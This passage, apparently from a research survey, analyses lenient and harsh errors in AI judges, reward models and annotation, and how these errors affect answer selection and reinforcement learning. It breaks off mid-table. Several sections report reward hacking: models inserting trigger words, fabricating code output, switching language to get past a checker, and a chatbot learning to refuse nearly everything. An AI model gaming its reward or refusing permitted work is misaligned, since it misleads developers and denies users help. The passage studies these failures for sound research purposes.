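Developers also prompt general AI models to act as judges, without training them on labels for the task, and can use their verdicts as rewards. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers, phones and websites. Each judge read the agent's account of its steps, looked at the last five screenshots and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people had labelled every recording, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements.

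Of the 27 judges, 23 accepted failures at a higher rate than they rejected successes. The table shows L and H for some of the judges, calculated from the paper's figures. The hard set contains 284 recordings, most of which the human annotators had disagreed about.

| Judge | L, all | H, all | L, hard set | H, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 19% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 13% | 37% | 37% |
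| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12% | 7% | 35% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 3% | 55% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 0.2% | 99% | 1% |

Sun and colleagues name GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku as strict. By their figures, GPT-5.4-mini also leans strict, and GPT-5 does very slightly. But across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. The mix of recordings explains only a little of this, because 57% were failures, and equal error rates on failures and successes would have produced about 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection.

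However, the human graders were strict, and they failed any agent that gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer. The judges' prompt contained the same rule, but a judge that did not apply it would make lenient errors that some users would not consider errors.

The judges' most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as complete, often after the agent had said it was done. When the researchers removed the agent's written account, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots altered only 5–7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. The judges were evidently relying on the agent's account, and a confident claim of success influences them much as a pre-annotation influences a tired annotator.

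### Judges that a note can sway

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in an experiment with four judges that could check an agent's work themselves, for example by querying a database or running code. Each judge first gave its normal verdict, then judged the same work again with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows how often a false note overturned a correct verdict.

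| Test set | Note says the agent failed | Note says the agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61% | 34% |
| File tasks | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified (software repairs) | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five test sets, it was easier to persuade judges to reject good work than to accept bad work. SWE-Bench-Verified supplied about half of the items. With it included, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B were slightly easier to persuade towards a verdict of success, but without it all four judges were easier to persuade towards a verdict of failure.

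This is compatible with the *OSReward* results, because Sun and colleagues measured what judges do when nobody suggests a verdict, while Brown and colleagues measured how far a suggestion moves them. Their design may also favour the failure notes. A success note can overturn a correct verdict only if the agent failed and the judge had already noticed the failure, often despite the agent's claim to have finished. Another claim of success may have little effect on that judge.

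The suggestions changed verdicts even when the judges had checked the work correctly. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the database, then failed the agent because the expert had said so. For the two Claude judges, 67–75% of the overturned verdicts followed this pattern. Even a hedged remark from somebody who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. If a developer has a cheap model screen the data first and shows its verdicts to a better judge, the final labels will therefore contain some of the screener's errors, whether lenient or harsh.

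### Do safety classifiers flag too much?

Some models clearly lean one way, such as Redwood's injury classifiers, which use a very low threshold. Others, such as Qwen3Guard, can lean either way depending on the mode the user chooses.

Counts of false alarms can exaggerate harshness when most comments are acceptable. The TikTok classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained on human labels made 1.9 to 2.7 false alarms per miss. If the test comments had the same mix as the wider collection, with about 3.5 acceptable comments for each hostile one, H was only about half to three quarters of L. A hostile comment was therefore more likely to be misclassified than an acceptable one.

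### Lenient models from perfect labels

A reward model can be lenient even if every label in its training data is right. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 steps, 30 of which are wrong. The best score it can give each one is a 70% chance of being correct. *ProcessBench* tests commonly use a cut-off of 0.5, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does, so all 100 steps pass, including the 30 wrong ones. L is therefore 100% and H is zero for this group.

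Many such groups come from subtle mistakes, which people also find hard to spot. On OlympiadBench, the first three experts agreed on 85% of the correct solutions but only 53% of the faulty ones, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because the experts could not agree. For faulty solutions, experts could disagree about where the error was as well as whether there was one.

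A shortage of bad examples has a similar effect, because a model predicts the more common label when the evidence is unclear. Most labelled steps in PRM800K are correct. Sun and colleagues report that open data for computer-use agents contains few well-documented failures.

The kind of problem also matters. PRM800K covers only problems from MATH, and the model trained on it found fewer errors on the two olympiad-level sets. Unfamiliar problems cannot fully explain the missed errors, though, because the model also missed half of the errors on MATH.

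Sometimes much of a reward model's leniency or harshness comes from the cut-off score. Zheng and colleagues tested another reward model, Skywork-PRM-1.5B, with the cut-off that worked best on school maths, and it accepted 26.0% of correct OlympiadBench solutions. A cut-off chosen for OlympiadBench raised this to 47.5%, while the share of errors found stayed at about 15%.

Label errors would add to this. Lenient labels make a cut-off of 0.5 act like a higher one, so the model also passes some steps that are more likely to be wrong than right. It would still catch steps that are almost certainly wrong, unless annotators missed more than about half of that kind of mistake. Default labels are therefore most likely to matter for doubtful steps and for types of error that annotators nearly always overlook.

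### What would show that defaults are the cause?

The most direct test would be to randomly assign annotators to two screens showing the same AI-written solutions. On one screen, annotators would click the wrong steps and the rest would default to correct, while on the other they would click the correct steps and the rest would default to wrong. Researchers would then train the same model on each set of labels and test both models, at the same cut-off, against verdicts from experts who had used neither screen.

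If defaults matter, the first model should be more lenient than the second. Hard problems, a lack of real mistakes in the data and the choice of cut-off would affect both models alike, so they could not explain a gap between them. A third group with a forced-choice screen would show which default had caused more error.

None of the studies cited here changed only the interface and then measured a reward model for language-model outputs. Kern and colleagues came close with their five screen layouts, but they trained classifiers on tweets and did not report how many tweets each classifier flagged. Zhang and colleagues showed that changing the labels alone can switch a reward model between lenient and harsh, but their labels were machine-generated.

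*ProcessBench* already provides the test material. Its 2,221 faulty solutions are enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points in L between two models, but researchers would have to repeat the training several times to rule out chance differences between runs. Most of the cost would be paying people to label the same training solutions twice.

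## Do lenient and harsh errors do equal damage when the reward is used?

The damage depends on how a developer uses the reward. In selection, a language model writes N answers to a question and the system delivers the one with the highest reward. In training, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model so that it writes answers with higher rewards. An error rate that ruins selection may only slow training. Training can also fail because of errors too rare to affect selection.

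### Picking one of N answers

The simplest reward is a yes/no verdict. Suppose that a share c of the model's answers is correct, and that the system delivers a random answer from those the reward model accepts. A reward model with no harsh errors accepts every correct answer and a share L of the wrong ones. As N grows, it becomes almost certain to accept something, but the share of accepted answers that are correct stays at

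c / (c + (1 − c) × L)

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) derives this ceiling. If 30% of answers are correct and L is 20%, accuracy can't exceed 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14) = 68%. Drawing more answers doesn't help, because correct answers and accepted wrong ones stay in the same ratio.

With harsh errors alone, every accepted answer is correct, so the system fails only when it accepts none. That becomes less likely as the number of answers grows, so accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that harsh errors only slow this improvement, whereas lenient errors limit the accuracy the system can reach.

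That conclusion holds only for a reward model that makes no lenient errors at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for both kinds together. If s is the share of answers that the reward model accepts, c(1 − H) + (1 − c)L, then

accuracy = [c(1 − H) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The table applies it to a model that answers 30% of questions correctly on each attempt. A question counts as failed if the reward model accepts none of the answers.

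| Reward model | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30% | 76% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Lenient only (L = 20%) | 30% | 61% | 68% | 68% |
| Harsh only (H = 50%) | 15% | 48% | 93% | 100% |
| Both | 15% | 39% | 52% | 52% |

When lenient errors are also present, harsh errors lower the ceiling from 68% to 52%, because they remove correct answers from the accepted pool and leave the wrong ones in it. The lenient reward model does better than the harsh one when the system draws four answers, but worse when it draws 16. Iyengar proves that the loss from lenient errors is at most N × L, where N is the number of answers drawn and L is the lenient error rate. With four answers and an L of 1%, the loss is therefore at most four points.

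The ceiling is lowest on hard questions. If only 5% of answers are correct and L is still 20%, the ceiling falls to 21%. For the same reason, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns developers that an answer is more likely to be a lenient error if it passes a checker only after many failed attempts.

Most reward models give each answer a score instead of marking it right or wrong, and the system delivers the answer with the highest score. As the system samples more answers, its accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. A reward model that scores many wrong answers at 0.6 can still select well if correct answers score 0.95. Training-label errors that occur at a constant rate should therefore do little harm in this setting, unlike errors that change the order of the scores.

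In practice, selection does level off. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that choosing by reward model score or by majority vote stopped improving at around 100 answers, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising past 95%. Using several judges does not reliably solve this. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among the judges lowers the accuracy at which selection levels off if it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened on the maths problems but not on GPQA, a test of science questions.

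### An attempt to make a reward model less lenient

Agrawal and colleagues blame the leniency of process reward models partly on training data in which most steps are correct, and partly on training that scores each step by itself. They propose PRISM, which further trains an existing reward model on pairs of steps. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect next step for the same partial solution, and the training uses only the difference between their scores.

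PRM800K's labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more without new human labels, the researchers took a later step from a solution and presented it as a wrong next step, such as giving the root of an equation before the simplifications that lead to it. This raised the total to about 220,000. Training began with pairs the model already separated clearly and moved on to closer ones. The researchers discarded pairs in which the model preferred the wrong step, reasoning that it couldn't learn from them reliably, but these pairs include some of the mistakes that most need correcting.

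The table shows the results on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgments.

| Reward model | L | H |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Trained on the added data, one step at a time | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The pairwise method clearly made a difference, but harshness (H) tripled. The added pairs may account for some of this because, as the researchers acknowledge, a step that appears too early can still be correct.

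On *ProcessBench*, the trade was less favourable. For the OlympiadBench problems, the share of faulty solutions in which the model found the first error rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. F1 therefore fell from 66.7 to 64.8, although the abstract reports an improvement on this benchmark. (The headings of these columns appear to be the wrong way round in the paper, since its text describes the opposite movement.)

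PRISM improved selection by up to 33% when the system chose among complete answers and by up to 22% when the reward model guided the writing step by step. These experiments summed the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer, so they don't test the ceiling formula directly.

The training results are harder to interpret. A small language model trained on PRISM's scores got 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for one trained on the original reward model's scores. On five other tests, it did better on two and worse on two, and both models scored zero on the fifth. The paper doesn't give the language model's scores before training. But Gupta and Joshi list a case, from a paper by Agrawal, in which training on a process reward model lowered GSM8K accuracy from 71.11% to 31.16%. The second figure matches the score of PRISM's comparison model to two decimal places. If both figures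 come from the same run, PRISM reduced the harm from the original reward, but training still left the language model far worse on GSM8K than before.

### Why constant errors mostly slow training

Let the true reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With constant error rates, a correct answer earns 1 − H on average and a wrong one earns L, so

expected reward = L + (1 − L − H) × true reward

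If L is the chance that a wrong answer is marked correct and H is the chance that a correct answer is marked wrong, the average reward is a shifted and scaled copy of the true reward. The shift, L, is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answers training favors. The scale, 1 − L − H, shrinks the advantage of being correct. If L is 20% and H is 10%, a correct answer receives 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. Answering correctly is still the best policy. If L and H add up to 1, the gap disappears. If they add up to more than 1, wrong answers receive more reward than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

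Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this on Python programming problems in *Rate or Fate?*. They trained a small language model with GRPO, which compares rewards within a group of answers to the same question. They flipped verdicts at random and averaged five runs for each setting. The model solved about 13% of the test problems before training.

| L | H | Reward gap (1 − L − H) | Solved after training |
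|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever the gap was clearly positive and collapsed when it was negative. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so we can't tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training. In theory they would, unless the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, as many do. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and it performs worse at that point when the gap is smaller.

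With the gap fixed at 0.3, lenient errors did 1.4 points more damage than harsh ones. A formula from Rad and colleagues may explain why. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the gap that drives learning is (1 − L − H) / σ. At an accuracy of 13%, this is about 1.6 with only harsh errors and 0.7 with only lenient ones, because a reward that is nearly always 0 varies less than one that is often 1. (The difference is smaller in groups of eight answers, many of which contain no rewarded answer.) At an accuracy of 90%, the figures are 0.7 and 1.8, so harsh errors should then do more damage. The paper presents its result as support for its theory of late training, but that part of the theory predicts that lenient errors do less damage.

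### The same noise in selection and training

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same faulty checker for selection and training, with a one-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K. For selection, the checker chose among 32 answers to each of 512 questions. For training, its verdicts served as the reward in GRPO, and Hou measured the result with the exact checker. The table shows how much of the improvement from a perfect checker remained with the faulty one.

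| Checker | Selection | Training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 10% of verdicts | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| Flips 30% of verdicts | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| Checks only the format | about 0% | 30% and 16% |

(The training figures for 30% flips come from a different set of questions, at an earlier point in training.)

Flipping 10% of verdicts cut selection accuracy from 77% to 53%. Iyengar's formula, applied to the model's average accuracy of 21%, would give about 70%. The actual figure is probably lower because questions differ in difficulty, and lenient errors do the most damage on hard ones. Training averages errors over thousands of answers, but selection returns one answer per question, so a single lenient error can determine which answer is returned.

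By the formula above, GRPO's division by σ cancels only part of the shrinkage of the gap, although Hou also argues that it cancels all of it. At 20% accuracy, flipping 10% of verdicts reduces the rescaled gap from 2.5 to 1.8, because the flips also add variation. The optimiser, which adjusts the size of each training step, may have made up for much of the rest. The experiment flipped "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts at the same rate, so it compares two uses of a reward, not two kinds of error. It also trained with the perfect checker only once.

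### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The checker that looked only at format did much more damage in training than random flips. Its errors followed a rule, and the model learned that rule. 97% of the model's answers ended up in the right format, but most of those were wrong.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by training two models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a different fault in the checker each time. The table shows how often the trained models got new sums right.

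| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

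Random leniency did fairly little harm, and for OLMo it did less than random harshness. Predictable lenient errors did far more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, L rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. Nearly every answer earned the reward, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model behaved differently when using them. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum correctly, so accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse. The model got "python" into its answers by writing code followed by invented output. Three-word phrases showed the same pattern in further experiments, doing the most damage when the model already used them often and answers containing them were usually wrong. Phrases that usually appeared in wrong answers but were rare, such as "let me verify", did no harm because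 the model had largely stopped using them before it could exploit them. In another run, a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", and the fault made no difference.

The initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to the final accuracy of the trained model. The researchers showed this most directly by halving the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it allowed only overestimates or only underestimates. Both the full and the half range produce only lenient errors, and the half range produces fewer at the start, yet the models trained with the half range ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The full range rewarded overestimates and underestimates equally, while the half range steadily pushed the model away from the right answer in one direction.

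### When a model grades itself

Lenient errors can also grow when the reward comes from the model being trained. In one common method, the model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer counts as correct. Suppose nine of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, four are right and three are wrong in other ways. The majority rule rewards nine of the 12 wrong attempts (L = 75%) and none of the right ones (H = 100%). The two rates add up to more than 100%, so training on this question makes the model worse and more confident, and the wrong majority grows.

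Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found that errors under such methods accumulated during training and drifted towards rewarding wrong answers. They tested whether the direction of error mattered in itself by controlling the errors in a separate arithmetic experiment. For the same total amount of error, the model ended up more accurate when more of the errors were harsh.

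Their remedy pools the answers of two models, gives partial credit to minority answers when the models are unsure, and merges the models after training. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 25.7% before training, 33.0% after training on a single model's majority answers, 37.5% with the pooled method and 38.9% with an answer key. A confident error by one model no longer determines the reward alone, though both models can still make the same mistake.

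### Which assumption makes leniency harmless?

Leniency does little lasting harm in training if the error rate is constant, because nothing the model writes can raise its chance of an undeserved reward. If the errors depend on something the model can control, the model can produce more of them, and L grows during training. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from 58 studies. In one of them, incomplete tests for code inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, apparently because the model found no way to exploit the gaps. In another, a language-model judge accepted answers that merely opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

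Selection needs no such learning. As the system draws more answers, some wrong ones get through, so even a constant L sets a ceiling. But a trigger that appears in one answer in a thousand rarely affects a choice among four answers, while training can make it common.

Default labels can produce either lenient or harsh errors. Lenient errors, the exploitable kind, arise when annotators leave "no problem" in place because a mistake is subtle or the tone is confident. The reward model can then learn to accept such mistakes, and a language model can learn to make them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on human feedback, so an L that looks tolerable before training may not remain tolerable afterward.

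### What harsh errors cost

Harsh errors waste correct answers. If H is 50%, a system needs on average twice as many attempts before it accepts a correct one. The loss is larger when a solution must pass at every step. If errors are independent and each step has PRISM's H of 12.7%, a correct ten-step solution would pass only 26% of the time, compared with 65% for the original reward model. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 maths answers rejected by real checkers, of which 38.5% were correct. Repairing these errors raised the accuracy of a model trained on the rewards from 51.8% to 54.5%.

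In training, harsh errors do the most damage on hard problems. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer. If the checker rejects half of the correct answers, only 34% of groups contain a rewarded answer. Harsh errors can also be most common on the hardest problems. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest.

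A model can sometimes learn to get around a harsh rule. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every answer in English, so H began close to 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector, and both then learned to do the sums. If the checker had rejected every answer to one type of question, the model could not have got around the rule and could have learned nothing about that type.

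Harsh errors can also steer a model. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) examined a checker that never accepted a wrong answer but rejected correct ones much more often in some languages than in others. The worst-affected language was English for two models and Japanese for a third, depending on how each model formatted its answers. Training a model on these verdicts would penalize its correct answers in that language.

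For a chatbot, the easiest way to avoid harsh errors is to refuse. Suppose a safety classifier wrongly rejects 5% of harmless, helpful answers about medicines but never rejects a refusal. If safety is the only reward, a refusal gets a reward of 1 and a helpful answer gets 0.95 on average, so training favours refusing. The small chatbot that the Qwen team trained on its strict classifier ended up refusing nearly everything. Refusing doesn't help a model in mathematics, because it gets no reward for declining to answer.

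## How can the direction of error be measured and corrected?

Rechecking flags cannot reveal lenient errors, because a lenient error leaves no flag. In the example of 1,000 chatbot responses, rechecking all 156 flags would reveal the 16 harsh errors but none of the 60 bad responses among the 844 that annotators left unflagged.

Lawyers have made this mistake when searching for documents. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched records about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found 20%. Their results looked good because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake this kind of accuracy for completeness.

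Checking a few unmarked items doesn't help if reviewers check flagged items more often and then pool the results. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented screening programme in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

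| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Disease found | Estimated total with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cases, which suggests that L is 9%. Scaling each row up to all its patients gives 50 missed cases out of 117, or 43%.

### Auditing the unmarked items

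The remedy is to draw a random sample of the unmarked items and judge it carefully. Lawyers call this an elusion test. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article by the law firm Hunton, describes a court that found the test a reasonable and proportionate way to look for missed documents.

Suppose reviewers relabel 300 of the 844 unmarked responses and find 21 bad ones. The whole pile then contains about 844 × 21/300 = 59. With the 140 correct flags,

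L = 59 / (59 + 140) = 30%

The 95% interval for the share of bad responses in the pile is 4.6% to 10.5%, which means 39 to 88 missed responses and an L between 22% and 39%. (The interval is slightly too wide because this calculation treats the pile as very large.) The size of L is therefore uncertain, but the direction of the error is clear, because even the low estimate of L is well above H, which is about 2%.

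The reviewers need to check the flags too. If they had assumed that all 156 were right, they would have estimated L at 27%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, also warns that sampling only the unflagged pile can overstate how much a search has found. The same people should judge both piles without seeing the original labels. If different reviewers with different standards judge each pile, the bias can go in either direction, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of medical methods.

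Reviewers can also overlook problems. If they caught only 80% of the bad responses in the sample, they would find 17 and estimate L at 25%. They are most likely to miss the polished answers that fooled the annotators. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators of fluent answers tended to fill gaps and resolve contradictions themselves instead of reporting them.

Rare problems require larger samples. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* gives a legal example in which reviewers check 1,078 discarded documents and find three relevant ones. The discard pile could contain between 60 and 810 relevant documents, and L could be between 1% and 17%. When counts are this small, a single item can change the estimate considerably. In the screening programme, finding one missed case instead of two would lower the estimate of L from 23% to 13%.

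A classifier can make the audit more efficient. Suppose it flags 100 of the 844 responses as suspicious, and these include 40 of the 60 misses. Reviewers could check all 100 and a random 200 of the rest. They would find about 40 misses in the first group and 5 in the second, and the interval for L would shrink to 26–37% with the same 300 checks. They must still sample the responses that weren't flagged, because the classifier may miss the same errors as the annotators.

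### Planting known errors

Another approach is to mix items with known answers, including some with planted errors, into the annotators' work and count how many of the bad items they accept. This needs no second opinion, because the correct labels are already known.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of L, however. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), researchers hid eight fallacious arguments among 72 others, and three annotators caught seven, seven and six of the eight. For an annotator who missed one, the 95% interval for L runs from 2% to 47%.

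A test also needs known good items, because an annotator who flags everything catches every planted error. An annotator who flags too little can look just as accurate if the test has only good items. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot uses personal information appropriately, includes both right and wrong responses. One AI judge, Qwen3-32B, wrongly flagged only 1.0% of the right responses but recognised only 29.0% of the errors.

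Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audited automated checks on answers to database questions, partly by planting in correct answers the failures each check was built to catch. Real errors can be of other kinds. In an illustrative example from the paper, a query correctly counts the two sites a table lists in one state, but the true answer is 213 because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago. If annotators catch the planted errors but miss ones like this, the test underestimates L.

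The bias can also go the other way. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to verify that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to spot than bugs from ordinary labelling work. But a labeller had already caught each of the ordinary bugs, so those were probably easier than average to spot.

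The same researchers trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out mistakes, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". A critic can find lenient errors with little human effort, but it cannot measure L, since nobody knows how many errors it also missed. Critics also report bugs that don't exist, so people have to confirm each reported bug.

### Assigning annotators to opposite defaults

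Audits and planted errors show how often annotators are wrong, but not whether the default causes the errors. To test this, a developer can randomly assign annotators to two versions of a screen that differ only in which answer is already selected. Suppose both groups label the same 1,000 responses, and the group whose screen starts at "acceptable" flags 156 while the group whose screen starts at "problem" flags 260.

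If the default affects a label only when the annotator makes no decision, the gap of 10.4 percentage points is the share of labels that the default determined. If the labels are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 7 to 14 points. The gap doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, so an audit is needed, which can start with the responses that the two groups labelled differently.

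If the test changes several things at once, it can't show which one caused the result. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained annotators at Google a new screen with a highlighting tool. Agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the annotators also had a new task, ranking several summaries instead of choosing the best, and they had used the old screen for six months. The drop could have come from the new screen, the new task or the lack of practice.

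Even without these complications, agreement is a poor guide to the effect of a default. Suppose two annotators each miss 30% of the bad responses. They agree on every bad response if both leave the same ones at "acceptable", but on only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) if their misses are independent. The shared default makes the labels look more reliable although L is the same, so agreement may fall when a developer removes the default.

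### What can the screen change?

The most direct change is to require an explicit answer for each item. People usually flag more items this way, but Smyth's students took about two and a half times as long, and the British interviews suggest that some of the extra flags would be wrong.

Another change is to make both answers take equal effort. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people rejected fewer claims when a rejection meant typing a correction. One remedy is to require a reason for either answer, but this adds a lot of work when most items are fine. If a reason takes a minute to write, requiring one for every flag takes 156 minutes in the running example, and requiring one for every response takes 1,000. A faster option is to have one team decide and a second team describe the problems. None of the experiments described here tested either remedy, so the case for them rests on evidence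 that unequal effort affects people's answers.

Storing "not judged" as an empty value takes very little programming, but the screen then needs a button such as "I checked this and found no problems". Without that button, an item that an annotator read carefully and found fine looks the same in the file as one they skipped. Some annotators will click the button without reading, which developers can detect by planting errors in some items. Developers also lose the skipped items as training data, and those may be the hardest ones. If "unsure" is kept as a separate answer, someone has to spend time judging a sample of the unsure items again.

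All of these changes can produce too many flags. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in short descriptions by comparing them with a longer source text. Experts rechecked some of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half of them. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as wrong. Only 24% of the workers had passed the attention checks, despite a bonus for doing so. Pressing such annotators to look harder for problems might only add harsh errors.

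A developer should therefore measure both error rates before and after a change. Suppose a forced-choice screen halves L from 30% to 15% but raises H from 2% to 6%. Among the 1,000 responses, lenient errors would fall from 60 to 30 while harsh errors would rise from 16 to 48. The total would barely change, from 76 to 78, so whether the new screen is better depends on which error does more harm.

### Inverting the noise

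When it is too late to change the screen, a developer who knows L and H can correct the results. Moving the cut-off, to 0.36 in this example, repairs the decisions of a finished filter. It is also possible to correct the labels before training, an idea that goes back to the 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues. If a flag counts as 1 and an unmarked response as 0, the corrected label is

(label − H) / (1 − L − H)

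With L at 30% and H at 2%, a flagged response gets 0.98 / 0.68 = 1.44 and an unmarked one gets −0.02 / 0.68 = −0.03. These values are odd for single responses but right on average. A bad response has a 70% chance of a flag, so its expected label is 0.7 × 1.44 − 0.3 × 0.03 = 1. An acceptable response has an expected label of 0. The corrected labels of all 1,000 responses add up to 200, the true number of bad ones.

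In training, each flagged response counts as 1.44 bad responses and −0.44 acceptable ones. The negative weight compensates for unflagged bad responses, which train the model to treat bad responses as acceptable.

The correction fails if L, the share of bad responses that annotators miss, depends on the content. Suppose half of the 1,000 responses sound confident and half sound hedged, with 100 bad ones in each half. Annotators miss 50% of the confident bad responses and 10% of the hedged ones, so L is still 30% overall.

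| | Confident | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged | 58 | 98 | 156 |
| Bad, after correction with L = 30% | 71 | 129 | 200 |
| Bad, after correction with separate rates | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Correcting with a single rate gives the right total, but confident responses still appear to be bad only about half as often as hedged ones, so a reward model trained on these labels would still learn to prefer confidence. Using separate rates for confident and hedged responses solves the problem, and the same audit could provide them. If reviewers checked 150 unmarked responses of each kind, they would find about 17 bad confident ones and 4 bad hedged ones. But they would first have to suspect that tone affects the labels, because the overall rate doesn't show this.

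### Treating blanks as unlabelled

A related approach treats flagged responses as bad and all others as unlabelled. Its best-known version, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, doesn't need an audit. The developer trains a classifier to predict which responses have flags, then averages its scores on flagged responses left out of training. If that average is 0.70, annotators flag 70% of bad responses, and dividing every score by 0.70 gives the probability that a response is bad.

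This works only if every flag is right, the text leaves no doubt about which responses are bad, and annotators flag a random selection of the bad responses. All three are strong assumptions, and the last is the most questionable.

In the confident and hedged example, even with no wrong flags, the 140 flagged responses would be 50 confident ones scoring 0.5 and 90 hedged ones scoring 0.9. Their average score is 0.76, so the estimate of L would be 24% instead of 30%. Dividing by that average would give a confident response that is certainly bad a 0.66 probability of being bad, and a hedged one an impossible 1.19. A kind of problem that annotators never flag would not affect the average, and the method would treat it as acceptable.

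### Correcting rewards during training

Recent work applies noise inversion to reinforcement learning. The noisy label is the reward, which is 1 if the checker accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. The corrected reward is (reward − L) / (1 − L − H).

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the two rates using a fifth of GSM8K's training problems. They altered the numbers in half of the correct answers and recorded which answers two reward models accepted. GRPO divides rewards by their observed spread, which cancels the correction, so they divided by an estimate of the spread without noise instead. The table shows the accuracy of a small Qwen model after training.

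| Reward model | L | H | No correction | Reward only | Reward and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
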